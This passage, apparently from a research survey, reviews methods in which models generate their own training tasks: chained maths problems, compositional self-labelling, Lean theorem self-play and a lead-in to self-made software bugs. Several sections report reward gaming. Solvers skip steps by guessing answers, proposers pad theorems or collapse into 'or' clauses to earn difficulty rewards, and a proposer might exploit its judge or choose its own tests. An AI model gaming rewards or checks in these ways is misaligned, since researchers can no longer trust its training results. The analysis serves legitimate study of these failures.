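Xu and colleagues next used depth as a curriculum. They trained the smallest model on single problems until it stopped improving, then on pairs, then on chains of three. Its average score rose from 28.1% to 34.4% and then 36.4%. Its score on the AIME 2024 maths competition rose from 23.3% to 33.0% and then 37.9%.

Training on chains helped much less without the earlier stages. A model trained only on pairs reached 30.3%, and one trained only on chains of three reached 29.8%, each with 12,000 prompts. The curriculum also used more training in total, which may explain some of its advantage, although the model had stopped improving on single problems before it moved on.

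Xu and colleagues also tried adapting the tasks to the learner, using a problem in a composite only once the current model always solved it. This version scored 30.4%, practically the same as the 30.3% from a fixed set of pairs. Matching individual tasks to the solver's current ability, which is the main appeal of a trained proposer, made no clear difference here.

In *h1* (2025), Motwani and colleagues chained school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset into longer ones. They rewarded only the final answer and lengthened the chains as training progressed. Accuracy on harder tests, including MATH-500 and AIME, rose by a factor of up to 2.06, and the method still outperformed other training methods when models had many attempts at each problem.

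They also prove that such a curriculum can need exponentially fewer samples than training on full-length chains from the start. A solver that gets each step right half the time will complete a ten-step chain about once in 1,000 attempts, so nearly all its early practice on such chains is wasted. If it first trains on short chains, where it succeeds far more often, and this raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will complete the ten-step chain in about 35% of attempts. This calculation is consistent with the failure in *Select and Improve*, where the model that had not practiced composition began with long chains.

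### Can the solver skip the first problem?

The method in *Composition-RL* allows a shortcut. The composite has the same answer as its last problem, so a solver that can recover the number the procedure removed from it doesn't need to solve the first problem.

In the simplification example, the solver can't deduce from the second problem that the missing number Y is 1, because the expression simplifies to 16p − (33 − 2Y) for any Y. But MATH has been public since 2021, so a solver might remember the original problem and fill in the 1 anyway.

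In other composites, the second problem reveals the value carried over from the first. One example from Xu and colleagues begins with a physics question about an iron core in a coil, whose answer is a relative permeability of 64. The link defines κ as 63 less than this, so κ = 1. The second problem involves a complex number x with x²⁰¹¹ = κ and x ≠ κ. The condition x ≠ κ only matters if κ is a solution of the equation, which is true of only one positive number, 1. A solver could therefore infer that κ = 1 without solving the physics problem.

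Models do reason this way on other problems. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes models that propose a plausible answer to a science question, often from memory, and then check only that it fits the stated conditions. It classifies 60% of the shortcuts on chemistry questions as this kind of answer guessing.

Xu and colleagues had a language model check whether each response found the right value of X. Only 0.43% of the responses they analysed reached the correct final answer with a wrong X, and they conclude that successful solvers rarely skip the first problem. But this check can't detect a solver that works backwards. If the solver guesses that κ is 1, it can use the linking sentence to get a permeability of 64, which the checker would mark as correct.

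The other evidence is more persuasive. When the prompt supplied the value of X, training on the composites gave an average of 28.0%, about the same as training on the original problems and below the 30.3% from ordinary composites. If solvers had usually recovered X without doing the first problem, supplying it should have made little difference. Solvers may still have skipped the first problem in some composites, and working backwards may itself be useful practice.

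Nobody seems to have published a direct test. The simplest would be to delete the first problem from each composite and see how often the solver still gets the answer. Another would be to change the sentence that links the two problems. If it read "Y is 5 less than X", Y would be 2 and the right answer would become 16p − 29, but a solver that had remembered the original problem would still answer 16p − 31. This second test resembles the renaming test that Helff and colleagues used to catch solvers that listed train labels.

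Changing the links in training would also remove much of the incentive to skip, but someone would have to calculate new answers, which is easy for an algebraic expression but hard for many other problems. Nested string functions don't have this problem because the computer runs the whole chain to get the answer.

### When a reward for the final answer teaches the steps

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) gives a theory of when training on final answers leads a model to the right intermediate steps. In the paper's simplified setting, the solver already has a fixed set of skills and chooses one at each step. A verifier checks only the final answer, and the solver trains on the attempts that pass.

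Their central quantity is the *task-advantage ratio* of a skill at a given step:

ρ = P(success if the solver chooses the skill) / P(success if it doesn't)

They prove that the average update to the solver's preference for that skill is proportional to

P(skill chosen | success) × (1 − P(skill chosen)) × (1 − 1/ρ).

The first two factors are never negative, so the direction of the change depends on the last. Training makes the skill more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if ρ is below 1, whether or not the skill is part of the solution the designers intended.

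Training converges on the right chain if, at every step, the right skill has a ratio of at least 1 + α, for some fixed α > 0, and every wrong skill has a ratio below 1. These bounds must hold for the starting solver and for every solver at least as likely to choose each right skill. The number of updates grows roughly with the square of the chain's length, and it is larger when α is small.

The size of α depends on the problem. If each wrong step halves the chance of a correct final answer, choosing the right skill at any step doubles that chance, however long the chain is. α is much smaller in a puzzle where the solver has to multiply together a hidden selection of numbers, each either 1 or −1. Any wrong selection still gives the right product half the time, so getting one choice right barely helps unless all the others are right. For a solver that starts by choosing at random which of ten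 numbers to include, α is only 1/512.

Barzilai and colleagues also give a small example in which training settles on the wrong solution. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the solver writes two more digits, each 1 or 2. The verifier accepts "1, 1" after either prompt and "2, 2" only after the prompt 1. Always writing 1 therefore succeeds every time, and always writing 2 succeeds half the time.

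Let p be the solver's initial chance of writing 1 at each step. If it writes 1 first, it succeeds with probability p, the chance that it writes 1 again. If it writes 2 first, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2, because it has to write 2 again and the prompt has to be 1. The two probabilities are equal at p = 1/3. A solver that starts above this value learns the perfect strategy of always writing 1, while one that starts below it, though also able to write 1, learns to write 2 every time and stays at a 50% success rate.

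The theory assumes that the solver keeps trying each prompt until it succeeds, but counts only the updates and leaves out the computation needed to find those successes. On a long chain that the solver almost never completes, this search could take far more computation than the updates themselves. The curriculum in *h1* reduces the computation spent on this search. The theory also keeps the skills fixed, while a real model gets better at the individual steps as it trains.

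The ratio still suggests when a solver would learn to skip a link. Suppose the solver finds the linking value with probability r if it works through the first problem and g if it guesses. The second problem is the same either way, so the ratio for doing the first problem is r/g. If guessing works 30% of the time and the solver gets the first problem right 95% of the time, the ratio is about 3.2 and training favours working through the problem. If the first problem is so hard that the solver gets it right only 10% of the time, the ratio falls to 0.33 and training favours guessing.

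Most of the problems in *Composition-RL* were on the safe side of this line. By step 250 of training, there were 69% of pairs for which the model always solved both source problems. The solver would have a stronger incentive to skip if designers used the same method to chain problems that it usually fails.

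## Chaining answers the model produced itself

In *Composition-RL* and the string experiments, the composite problems had known answers. When the answers aren't known, a model can solve the parts of a larger problem itself. A fixed rule then joins its answers into a label for the larger problem, and the model trains on that label without a verifier checking it.

### An early version with human help

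In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed a method of this kind, iterated amplification, to train systems on questions too hard for a person to answer or judge. A person splits the question into subquestions, copies of the model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes its copies more useful on harder questions.

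In the experiments, an algorithm took the person's place on five toy tasks. One task is to find where an item ends up after many repeats of the same shuffle. To find its position after 32 repeats, the algorithm queries the model for the position after 16, then queries it again for where an item starting from that position would be after 16 more.

The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. For each task, it needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting algorithm, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. Christiano and colleagues noted that the training questions must also cover every subquestion the splitting produces.

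### Joining answers into labels

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, studied when this kind of training keeps working and why it stops. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. Take a larger problem x and a plan π that splits it into parts x₁, …, xₘ.
2. Have the current model answer the parts, giving ŷ₁, …, ŷₘ. A later part may depend on an earlier answer.
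3. Apply a joining rule A to get the label ỹ = A(π, ŷ₁, …, ŷₘ).
4. Drop labels that fail an optional filter, which never sees the correct answer. Train the model to go from x to ỹ directly, along with practice on the original small problems.

The updated model then labels still larger problems. The researchers supply the plan, the joining rule and the filter. If f* gives the correct answer to any problem, the join is valid when

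A(π, f*(x₁), …, f*(xₘ)) = f*(x).

In words, correct answers to the parts must produce the correct answer to the whole.

They trained small transformers on three tasks:

- **Grid routes.** The model finds a route through a room. Corridors connect rooms into a chain, and the rule inserts the corridor moves between the rooms' routes. This join is always valid. Training starts with one room and ends with 13.
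- **Addition.** The rule splits both numbers into blocks and writes the block sums side by side. From 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, it gets 1133 + 2244 = 3377. The numbers grow from at most 7 digits to 23.
- **Longest run.** The model names the digit with the longest unbroken run in a string and gives the run's length. The rule joins two strings and keeps the longer of their two runs. The strings grow from at most 10 digits to 83.

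For comparison, other copies of each model labelled the larger problems without splitting them. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on problems larger than those in the starting data.

| Task | Starting model | Direct labels | Joined labels, no filter | Joined labels, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid routes, 2–13 rooms | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.9 | not needed |
| Addition, 8–23 digits | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.5 | 93.7 |
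| Longest run, 11–83 digits | 59.8 | 75.9 | 97.0 | 97.6 |

Direct labelling failed on grids and addition because the labels were wrong. Let ε be the share of joined labels with at least one wrong part, and ξ the share that would be wrong even if every part were right. At most ε + ξ of the joined labels are wrong, so they are more accurate than direct labels whenever ε + ξ is below the model's error rate on the whole problems.

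Direct labelling can work when a model generalises a little beyond its training data. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) took a model from 16-digit to 100-digit addition by adding one digit per round, with the numbers written backwards. With numbers written normally, they got from 10 digits to about 75 by discarding answers that were too short. When wrong labels build up, each round makes the next round's labels worse, which they call an *error avalanche*.

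Shin and colleagues tried the same length filter and one-digit steps on numbers written normally. Their model got no further than nine-digit addition in 16 rounds, because a wrong sum of the right length passes the filter. The same starting models, trained on joined labels, reached 23 digits in eight rounds. Lee and colleagues had started from numbers of up to 10 digits, rather than 7, which may have helped their model generalise.

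### Weak parts

The joining rule in the grid task never fails, so the task shows how much final accuracy depends on the starting model. A model that solved 99.4% of single rooms at the start ended with an average of 80.9% on chains of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% ended with 19.4%.

For the weaker model, 21.4% of the single-room routes used in the first round and 38.1% of the two-room labels were wrong. Independent errors would produce almost exactly the same two-room error rate (1 − 0.786² = 38.2%). By 13 rooms, 77.1% of its labels were wrong, compared with 4.7% for the stronger model. Walking each route through the grid would expose these errors, but the method doesn't use a verifier.

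The damage also depends on how much the errors overlap. Suppose each problem has ten parts, the model gets each part right 90% of the time, and any wrong part makes the label wrong. If all the errors fall on the same problems, 90% of the labels are right. If the errors are independent, about 35% are right. If no two errors fall on the same problem, none of the labels are right.

### Carries lost between blocks

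In addition problems, a label can be wrong even when the model solves every part. To add 1160 and 2245, the rule joins the results of 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105 to get 33105. The correct answer is 3405, because the 1 in 105 should carry into the block on its left.

Longer numbers have more places where a carry can be lost. Without a filter, 60.9% of labels were wrong in the first round and 83.5% in the last. The rule caused nearly all of these errors, so a more accurate model would have helped very little.

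The filter rejects any problem with a carry between blocks. With this filter, at most 2.4% of labels were wrong in any round. The final model could also solve problems that the filter would have rejected. Carries still occurred inside blocks, and the model had probably learned from them how to carry at other positions.

Another test supports this explanation. The researchers split the test problems for the starting model and joined its answers with the same rule. The joined answers were right 23.2% of the time, close to the 23.3% of test sums that have no carry between blocks. The trained model scored 93.7% without splitting, so it had learned to handle cases where the rule fails.

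### Runs that no label contains

The longest run in 01111 has four digits, and the longest in 11200 has two. Joining the strings makes 0111111200, which has six ones in a row, but the rule takes the longer of the two original runs and gives four. The filter prevents this error by rejecting pairs whose touching digits match.

The remaining joins are valid, but none produces a run longer than any in its parts. The parts come from the starting data or from earlier joins, so no accepted label in any round contains a run longer than the longest in the starting data. Shin and colleagues tested strings in which a run crosses the middle and is longer than any run in either half. With and without the filter, accuracy fell sharply as the difference grew and was close to zero when the run was three digits longer.

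Filtering worked for addition because the accepted problems still taught the model to carry. In the longest-run task, the rejected strings were the ones that could have taught it about longer runs. The researchers put this in general terms with a set of answers C that is closed under the rule, meaning that parts with answers in C always give a joined answer in C. Let p be the share of accepted problems whose correct answer lies outside C. If the filter removes every invalid join, then

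p ≤ Σᵢ P(the correct answer to part i lies outside C).

Here, C can be all runs no longer than the longest in the starting data. No part has an answer outside C, so p is zero, and neither more rounds of training nor a stricter filter can change that. The designers would have to add parts with longer runs or change the rule, for example by also requiring the runs at the two touching ends and adding their lengths when the digits match.

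This gap is easy to miss in an average score. If the labels are correct, a model that never gives an answer outside C but is otherwise perfect loses only p in average accuracy on the accepted problems. If 0.1% of those problems need such an answer, the model still scores 99.9%.

Ordinary test sets can miss the gap too. If every digit is equally likely, only about one 83-digit string in 14,000 has a run of seven or more, and the main test had 100 strings of each length. So the model could score 97.6% overall and still fail almost completely on strings built to contain longer runs.

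The abstract of an earlier version, also titled *Compositional Self-Improvement*, reported that models can still generalise to cases the filter removes. The later experiments support this for carries but not for long runs.

### Shell pipelines and multi-hop questions

Shin and colleagues then applied the method to pretrained language models. In one experiment, a two-billion-parameter Qwen model learned 119 single text-processing commands for the Bash shell. It then trained on its own labels for pipelines of two, three and four commands, in which each command's output becomes the next one's input. For "output the first 5 lines, then sort in descending order", the rule joins `head -5` and `sort -r` into `head -5 | sort -r`.

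In the first round, 90.6% of the joined labels were correct, compared with 7.9% of direct labels. After three rounds, the model trained on joined labels got 83% to 94% of pipelines right at each length from two to six commands, while direct labelling never passed 11%.

Some of the early gain came from learning the format, because the starting model answered about 70% of multi-step requests with a single command. But accuracy also rose on longer pipelines for which the model could already write each command separately, so it also got better at combining commands. Most of the longer test pipelines contained a pair of commands that had appeared together in training, which makes the results for five and six commands less surprising.

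Coverage also mattered here. The training pipelines excluded 30 of the commands, which the model continued to practise singly. Average accuracy was 88% on pipelines with none of these commands, 73% on those with one and 46% on those made up entirely of them. The gap is much smaller than for long runs, perhaps because the model had at least practised the excluded commands.

The other experiment used MuSiQue, a set of questions that take two to four steps to answer from supplied passages. For example, when asked what year the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died, the model first names King George III, then looks for the year of his death, 1820. After three rounds, joined labels beat direct labels by 15.5, 11.3 and 17.1 percentage points for models with two, four and nine billion parameters. Mistakes in the individual steps still limited the gains. Only 45% of the smallest model's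 first-round labels were correct, compared with 65% for the largest.

A correct label here doesn't prove that the model followed the steps. For the largest model, 70.5% of the labels for four-step questions were correct, but more than half of those correct labels came with an intermediate answer that differed from the reference. Some of these answers may differ only in wording. But the model also sees the original question and all the passages at the last step, so it can sometimes find the answer despite an earlier mistake, much as a model can skip the first problem in a chained maths task.

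Splitting problems at test time is a strong alternative to this training. The starting Bash model averaged 94.9% when it wrote each command separately and the rule joined them, while the trained model averaged 88.1% writing whole pipelines. The smallest MuSiQue model also did better with splitting. But splitting requires a plan and several model calls for every new problem, while the trained model answers in one call.

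### A warm start for reinforcement learning

Even imperfect labels can help reinforcement learning get started. Shin and colleagues trained a small transformer on chains of one or two string functions, like those used by Yuan and colleagues, then gave it chains of five. With reinforcement learning alone, it never produced a correct answer, so it earned no reward.

Another copy first trained briefly on 512 joined labels, of which 77% were correct. This raised its accuracy from zero to 11.5%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 19.2%, with half as many generated tokens as the failed run. On Python tasks that combine three functions, a warm start followed by reinforcement learning reached 55.6%, while reinforcement learning alone reached 54.3% and generated twice as many tokens.

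*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the benefit theoretically. It analyses a solver that tracks a changing state through a long computation, and proves that if a curriculum combines solutions of shorter blocks, the starting model needs to succeed only on those blocks, not on the whole sequence. *h1* proved a similar advantage for gradually lengthened chains.

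The benefit of reinforcement learning after a warm start varies between tasks. Ma and Anand found that, in their coloured-grid language, a model trained only on one-step programs produced no correct program in 512 attempts at each of 500 two-step tasks. After a warm start with 100 correct two-step examples, it solved 20.4% of such tasks within 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning added only 2.1 percentage points, and that advantage disappeared when the models with and without reinforcement learning each had 512 attempts. Ma and Anand's model had to work out an unknown program from examples, which may be harder to learn from rare successes than carrying out a list of named functions.

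## Self-made theorems in Lean

Shin and colleagues' solver sometimes trained on wrong answers because nothing checked its joined labels. Formal mathematics removes that risk. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough that a computer can check them. The program that checks them, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and results already proved.

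A solver therefore can't earn reward with an invalid proof. A false theorem earns the proposer nothing either, because every attempt to prove it fails and its solve rate is zero. Any problem must come from the choice of theorems, since a true theorem with a correct proof can still be useless as practice. For example, if a theorem's premises contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and the solver only has to find the contradiction.

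### Minimo and STP

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) introduces Minimo, a system that starts with only axioms and an untrained language model. Minimo works in Peano, a formal language with a limited choice of proof steps, and covers logic, arithmetic and group theory. An untrained model would almost never write a valid statement by chance, so the system allows only continuations that can still lead to one. The same model then guides the search for a proof of that statement.

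Minimo measures a theorem's difficulty by how improbable its proof was under the current model. It labels a theorem hard if its proof is among the least probable 10%, and the proposer learns to write theorems of a requested difficulty. In the first round, the search proves only 10% to 20% of the proposals, so the system also learns from failed searches. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 can't succeed, but it may prove 2 + 1 = 3 along the way, and the system keeps that theorem and its proof. Without this step, the proposer ended up writing only easy theorems.

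Over five rounds, the theorems became harder for any fixed version of the solver. The solver also proved more theorems from a logic textbook and a game that teaches Lean, although it had trained on neither. But Poesia and colleagues acknowledge that most of the added difficulty came from longer and more complicated statements. In group theory, the last round's theorem with the longest proof was:

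for every g, if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²)))

Here e is the identity element, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. Both sides are simply e, but the formal proof takes nine steps.

Minimo's measure of difficulty rewards this kind of padding. A proof's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If the model has an 80% probability of finding each step, a three-step proof has a probability of 51% and a nine-step proof 13%, although no single step is harder. Another cause, according to Poesia and colleagues, is that Minimo can't reuse the theorems it has proved. Every proof starts from the axioms, so the system can't build up the definitions and results that let mathematicians state deep theorems briefly.

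*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) applied self-play to Lean and to Isabelle, another proof checker, using models that already knew some mathematics. The proposer receives a theorem that the solver has proved, its proof, and a lemma (a supporting result) from that proof, and writes a related theorem. The solver then attempts the new theorem 32 times. The proposer trains on theorems that the solver proves in one to eight of those attempts.

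Dong and Ma added several safeguards:

- **Use of the lemma.** The new theorem's proof has to use the lemma that the proposer received. No lemma can appear in more than 10% of the prompts.
- **An elegance filter.** The system compares the length of each theorem's shortest proof with the length of its statement, and discards the fifth with the lowest ratios. This targets complicated statements that have short proofs.
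- **Matching to unproved statements.** The system matches each unproved statement in the dataset to the most similar new theorem, and gives theorems with more matches more weight in the proposer's training, up to a limit.

In Isabelle, the system also rejects theorems equivalent to the one in the prompt.

Dong and Ma added the matching step because, in early experiments, the proposer wrote mostly algebraic manipulations after several rounds, even when its prompts included number theory. They attribute this partly to their dataset, LeanWorkbook, which contains many inequalities.

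The elegance filter lets a bloated statement through if its proof is long too. It also always removes the lowest-scoring fifth, so if every statement becomes more bloated, the cutoff drops too.

One of the examples Dong and Ma picked to show the quality of their final theorems states that the remainder of xⁿ − 1 divided by x − 1 is at most 1. The theorem in the prompt already implied that this remainder is always 0. Dong and Ma acknowledge that the new version is unusual and its bound looser than necessary, but suggest that it may help the model connect algebra with number theory.

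STP nevertheless proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier system. Many of the rest are impossible to prove because of missing assumptions or translation errors. Dong and Ma checked 20 unproved statements by hand, found that 13 could not be proved, and estimated from this that the highest possible score is between 39% and 69%.

The new theorems helped because the solver could prove many of them. At one point in the Isabelle run, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at unproved dataset statements succeeded, while the solver proved at least 47% of the generated theorems. Adding proofs of the generated theorems to the final round of training raised the score on miniF2F, a separate test of high-school mathematics, from 58.3% to 61.2%.

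### Adding a guide

Bailey and colleagues, including Dong and Ma, ran self-play for much longer. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a *guide*, a language model that judges the proposer's theorems. The solver, proposer and guide all start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs.

The aim is to prove as many of 3,323 fixed target theorems as possible. Other researchers had translated these automatically from ordinary maths problems. To select them, the team used older provers to remove easy theorems and theorems whose negation had a proof, then used GPT-5 mini to remove others that looked impossible.

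Each round has four steps:

1. For each target that the solver has never proved, the proposer writes a simpler theorem that should help with it.
2. The solver attempts every target and every new theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The guide reads each new theorem alongside its target and scores it.
4. The solver trains on correct proofs of theorems that it solved in at most half of its attempts. The proposer trains on a reward that combines the solve rate with the guide's score.

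That reward is a product:

R = R_solve × R_guide

R_solve is the difficulty reward from Absolute Zero, 1 − s, except that it is also zero for the easiest 30% of theorems in the batch. For the other factor, the guide rates relevance to the target from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 1 if any premises are unnecessary and 0 otherwise. Then

R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)),

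except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes it zero. The table applies these rules to four invented cases, before the system rescales the rewards within each batch.

| New theorem | Solve rate | R_solve | R_guide | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and directly useful | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 5.25 |
| Simple but unrelated to the target | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 3.5 |
| Related, but a tangle of "or" clauses | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
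| Simple and useful, but too hard | 0 of 8 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Multiplying the two factors means a high score on one can't make up for a zero on the other, as it could in Absolute Zero, where the complexity bonus was added. But the guide's score is a sum, so a tidy theorem unrelated to its target can still get a fair score.

Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets each method had solved so far and used it to estimate the method's ceiling, the level at which it would stop improving. SGS's estimated ceiling was 7% higher than that of their best ordinary reinforcement learning method, and SGS passed that method's ceiling within 80 rounds. It also overtook STP after about a million generated answers.

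After 6.3 million generations, the small model had solved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of the same model solved with four attempts per target. The comparison is useful but unequal, because the small model had used about 1,900 generations per target and had trained on the targets themselves. Its score counts every target solved at least once during training, so it doesn't measure how well the model would do on new theorems.

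SGS also solved nearly 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. However, SGS generated eight million answers and the reinforcement learning run generated four million, so some of the difference may come from the extra attempts.

### The collapse into "or"

To test the guide, Bailey and colleagues ran the same system with R_solve as the proposer's only reward. Fewer than 10% of the target theorems have a conclusion of the form "A or B". Without the guide, more than 80% of the proposer's theorems came to have this form, and their conclusions became nearly ten times as long as those of the targets. With the guide, both measures stayed close to those of the targets.

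The collapse began after about four million generations. From then on, the proposer without the guide produced many more theorems that the solver could sometimes prove. This gave the solver more material to train on but didn't help it prove more targets.

This shortcut may be attractive because it is safe. If A is true, then "A or B" is true whether or not B is, so a proposer can add "or" clauses to a provable theorem without any risk of making it false. Adding "and B" would carry that risk. The empty wrapper in Absolute Zero was similarly safe.

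Extra clauses can also lower the solve rate. Suppose the solver can prove A every time, so A alone earns nothing. The proposer adds four plausible clauses that the solver can't prove, and the solver picks one of the five at random. It now succeeds in 20% of its attempts, and the average R_solve over eight attempts is about 0.63. Training on the successes teaches the solver to pick A in this theorem, but it could already prove A. The theorem is also less useful than A as a step towards the target, because it establishes only that at least one of the five clauses is true.

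Bailey and colleagues don't report how the solver proved these theorems, so this explanation is only plausible. Some theorems also need an "or". One target, for example, requires the solver to treat different orderings of three side lengths as separate cases. Late in training, the proposer with the guide wrote a related theorem that assumed one ordering, a natural step towards the full proof. The proposer without the guide wrote a convoluted chain of alternatives for the same target.

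### Changing the proposer and the solver

The researchers also varied other parts of the system.

| Version | Number of targets solved | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Highest | The new theorems stayed similar in form to the targets |
| No guide | Slightly lower | Long "or" conclusions took over |
| Frozen proposer | Lower again, but above ordinary reinforcement learning | The supply of useful theorems shrank |
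| No targets in the prompt and no guide | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning | The new theorems were difficult but didn't help with the targets |
| Full SGS with a different training method for the solver | Same estimated ceiling as that method without self-play | The proposer received almost no reward |

**Showing the proposer a target mattered most.** Without one, the proposer was given a fixed prompt asking for an interesting theorem from any area of mathematics. It learned to write many theorems of suitable difficulty, but the solver gained nothing on the targets. The version with no guide used the same reward but showed its proposer a target each time, and it did much better. A difficulty reward can therefore help when something else keeps the tasks relevant.

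**A frozen proposer can't drift, but its theorems become less useful.** In this version, the proposer saw the targets but never trained. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote, so fewer of them remained useful for training. The proposer trained without a guide did better overall, even though its reward was flawed.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, which used a similar approach successfully. When AlphaProof can't solve a problem by search, a language model writes variants of it, such as simplifications and generalisations, and the prover trains on them. According to Bailey and colleagues, the language model is a fixed Gemini model.

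Training on variants raised AlphaProof's solve rate by 15 percentage points on two sets of competition problems, compared with a 12-hour search on one of Google's AI chips. This training used up to hundreds of chip-days per problem. A fixed generator may stay useful for longer here because it can write millions of variants and each round of training concentrates on particular problems. In STP and SGS, a false theorem only wastes the solver's attempts, but AlphaProof makes some use of false statements in its main training because it tries to disprove theorems as well as prove them.

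**A solver that gives nearly identical answers leaves the proposer without reward.** The researchers replaced the solver's usual training method with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares several answers to the same problem. The solver's answers soon became nearly identical, so solve rates clustered at 0 and 1. The proposer gets no reward at those rates, and it stopped learning.

With the usual method, the solver's answers stayed varied. Bailey and colleagues suggest that CISPO could still work with a reward for varied answers or a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The proposer had the same guide and reward formula as in the successful run, though its lack of reward could be mistaken for an inability to write good theorems.

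### How much did the guide help?

The estimated ceiling was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. The difference of 1.6 percentage points corresponds to about 53 of the 3,323 targets.

Bailey and colleagues tested the reliability of these estimates by refitting the curve 100 times to random halves of the main run's data. The estimated ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. The guide's advantage is only slightly larger. If both estimates have independent errors of this size, their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, as large as the advantage. Removing the last 30% of the data also lowered the full system's ceiling by 1.6%. These checks reuse data from one run, so they don't show how much the result would vary across training runs.

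The observed results are better evidence than the fitted ceilings. The version with the guide solved more targets at every point in training, and the guide kept the theorems from collapsing into "or" statements. The lead began before the collapse, so the guide probably also helped in other ways, perhaps by favouring relevant theorems. The collapse came late, so a longer run might have widened the gap.

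The larger claim is that a language model can judge whether a smaller problem will help with a bigger one. The experiment supports this only weakly, because people found the main flaw first. The researchers read the theorems from a long test run, looked for flaws and told the guide to mark down theorems that had them. The final instructions list conclusions with several unrelated "or" clauses as a fault, and the scoring rule gives theorems with this fault zero reward. The guide was therefore applying a rule against a known shortcut, which doesn't show that it would have noticed a new one.

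A stronger test would be to give the guide general instructions that don't mention "or" and see whether the collapse still occurs. Another would be to train the proposer against the same guide for much longer, since a proposer can also learn to exploit a judge. The guide's scores stayed high throughout training, but scores alone can't rule out such exploitation. The theorems' normal length and form are more reassuring because the researchers measured them separately.

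In the rounds before the solver first proved a target, it also trained on more of the theorems written for that target. The theorems may have helped, but a solver that was improving at the topic for other reasons would also prove more of the easier theorems before the target. Bailey and colleagues think the hardest targets will need a guide that learns during training, for example from which theorems led quickly to a solution.

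### Theorems as a graph

In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) look for a measure of diversity that doesn't depend on a list of known faults. They treat each theorem as a node in a graph and link two theorems only if every solver of the type under study has similar success rates on both.

A solver counts as knowing a theorem if its success rate on that theorem is at least p. Success rates on linked theorems, called neighbours, differ by at most p/2, so a solver that knows one theorem succeeds on its neighbours at least p/2 of the time. If p is 0.5, the solver proves a neighbour in at least a quarter of its attempts, and eight attempts give at least a 90% chance of finding a proof. The solver can then train on that proof and move on to the next linked theorem. In the simplest version, the proposer picks a neighbour of a known theorem at random.

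Chen and Li prove that the number of known theorems grows exponentially if the graph is infinite and well connected. Take any finite group of theorems and count the links of each member. At least a fraction 1/κ of that total must lead out of the group, for some constant κ. After t rounds, with high probability, the number of known theorems is at least a constant times

((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²ᵗ,

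where ε is the largest share of each round's training theorems that the solver may fail to learn. If κ = 2 and ε = 5%, this lower bound grows by about 18% per round. The guarantee requires ε to be below 1/(2κ²), or 12.5% in this case.

A solver could raise its theorem count enough to meet this guarantee by proving ever longer sums, so Chen and Li also count the theorems within a small number of links, τ, of something the solver knows. If two solvers each know six theorems, but the first solver's are all in one tight cluster and the second's are spread over two, the second solver has more new theorems within reach.

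Their diversity measure applies this idea to the proposer's output. Start from a theorem that the proposer might write and follow τ random links. Let q(x) be the probability of ending at theorem x, and π(x) the share of time that an endless random walk would spend there. Then

diversity = 1 / Σₓ (q(x)² / π(x)).

Suppose the graph has two clusters of equal size, and every theorem has the same number of links. The diversity is 0.5 if the walks end evenly spread over one cluster, and 1, the maximum, if they end evenly spread over both. Twenty padded versions of one theorem would add little diversity if they all had the same neighbors in the graph.

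Chen and Li use this measure to design a better proposer. At each theorem, it sets the probability of moving to each neighbour to maximise the resulting diversity. Suppose each cluster contains 100 theorems, all linked to one another, and each theorem also has one link to each of four other clusters. A random proposer leaves its cluster in about 4% of steps, while the improved one leaves in about 80%. To apply this to real theorems, they propose training a model to turn each statement into a list of numbers, which the system can use to estimate how much two theorems' surroundings overlap. STP's matching step also compares theorems numerically, but it draws the proposer towards the unproved statements, while this method spreads its theorems apart.

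The paper contains proofs but no experiments, and its measure depends on the graph the designers choose. Because the links reflect success rates rather than shared ideas, a padded theorem that is much harder than the original can't have a direct link to it, and the measure might treat the two as different kinds of mathematics. The designers also need a practical way to list a theorem's neighbours, which the theory assumes they have.

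Chen and Li note two further limits of their proposer. Unlike the proposers in STP and SGS, it doesn't adapt to what the current solver can do. It also starts from a single theorem each time, so it can't combine "X implies Y" with "Y implies Z" to propose "X implies Z".

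## Self-made bugs in real software

Lean's kernel applies the same rules no matter who wrote the theorem, but ordinary software has no equivalent. Programmers rely on tests, which cover only part of what a program does, and a proposer that writes bugs may also get to choose the tests. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a system that lets the proposer do this, then worked out how a capable enough proposer could defeat it.

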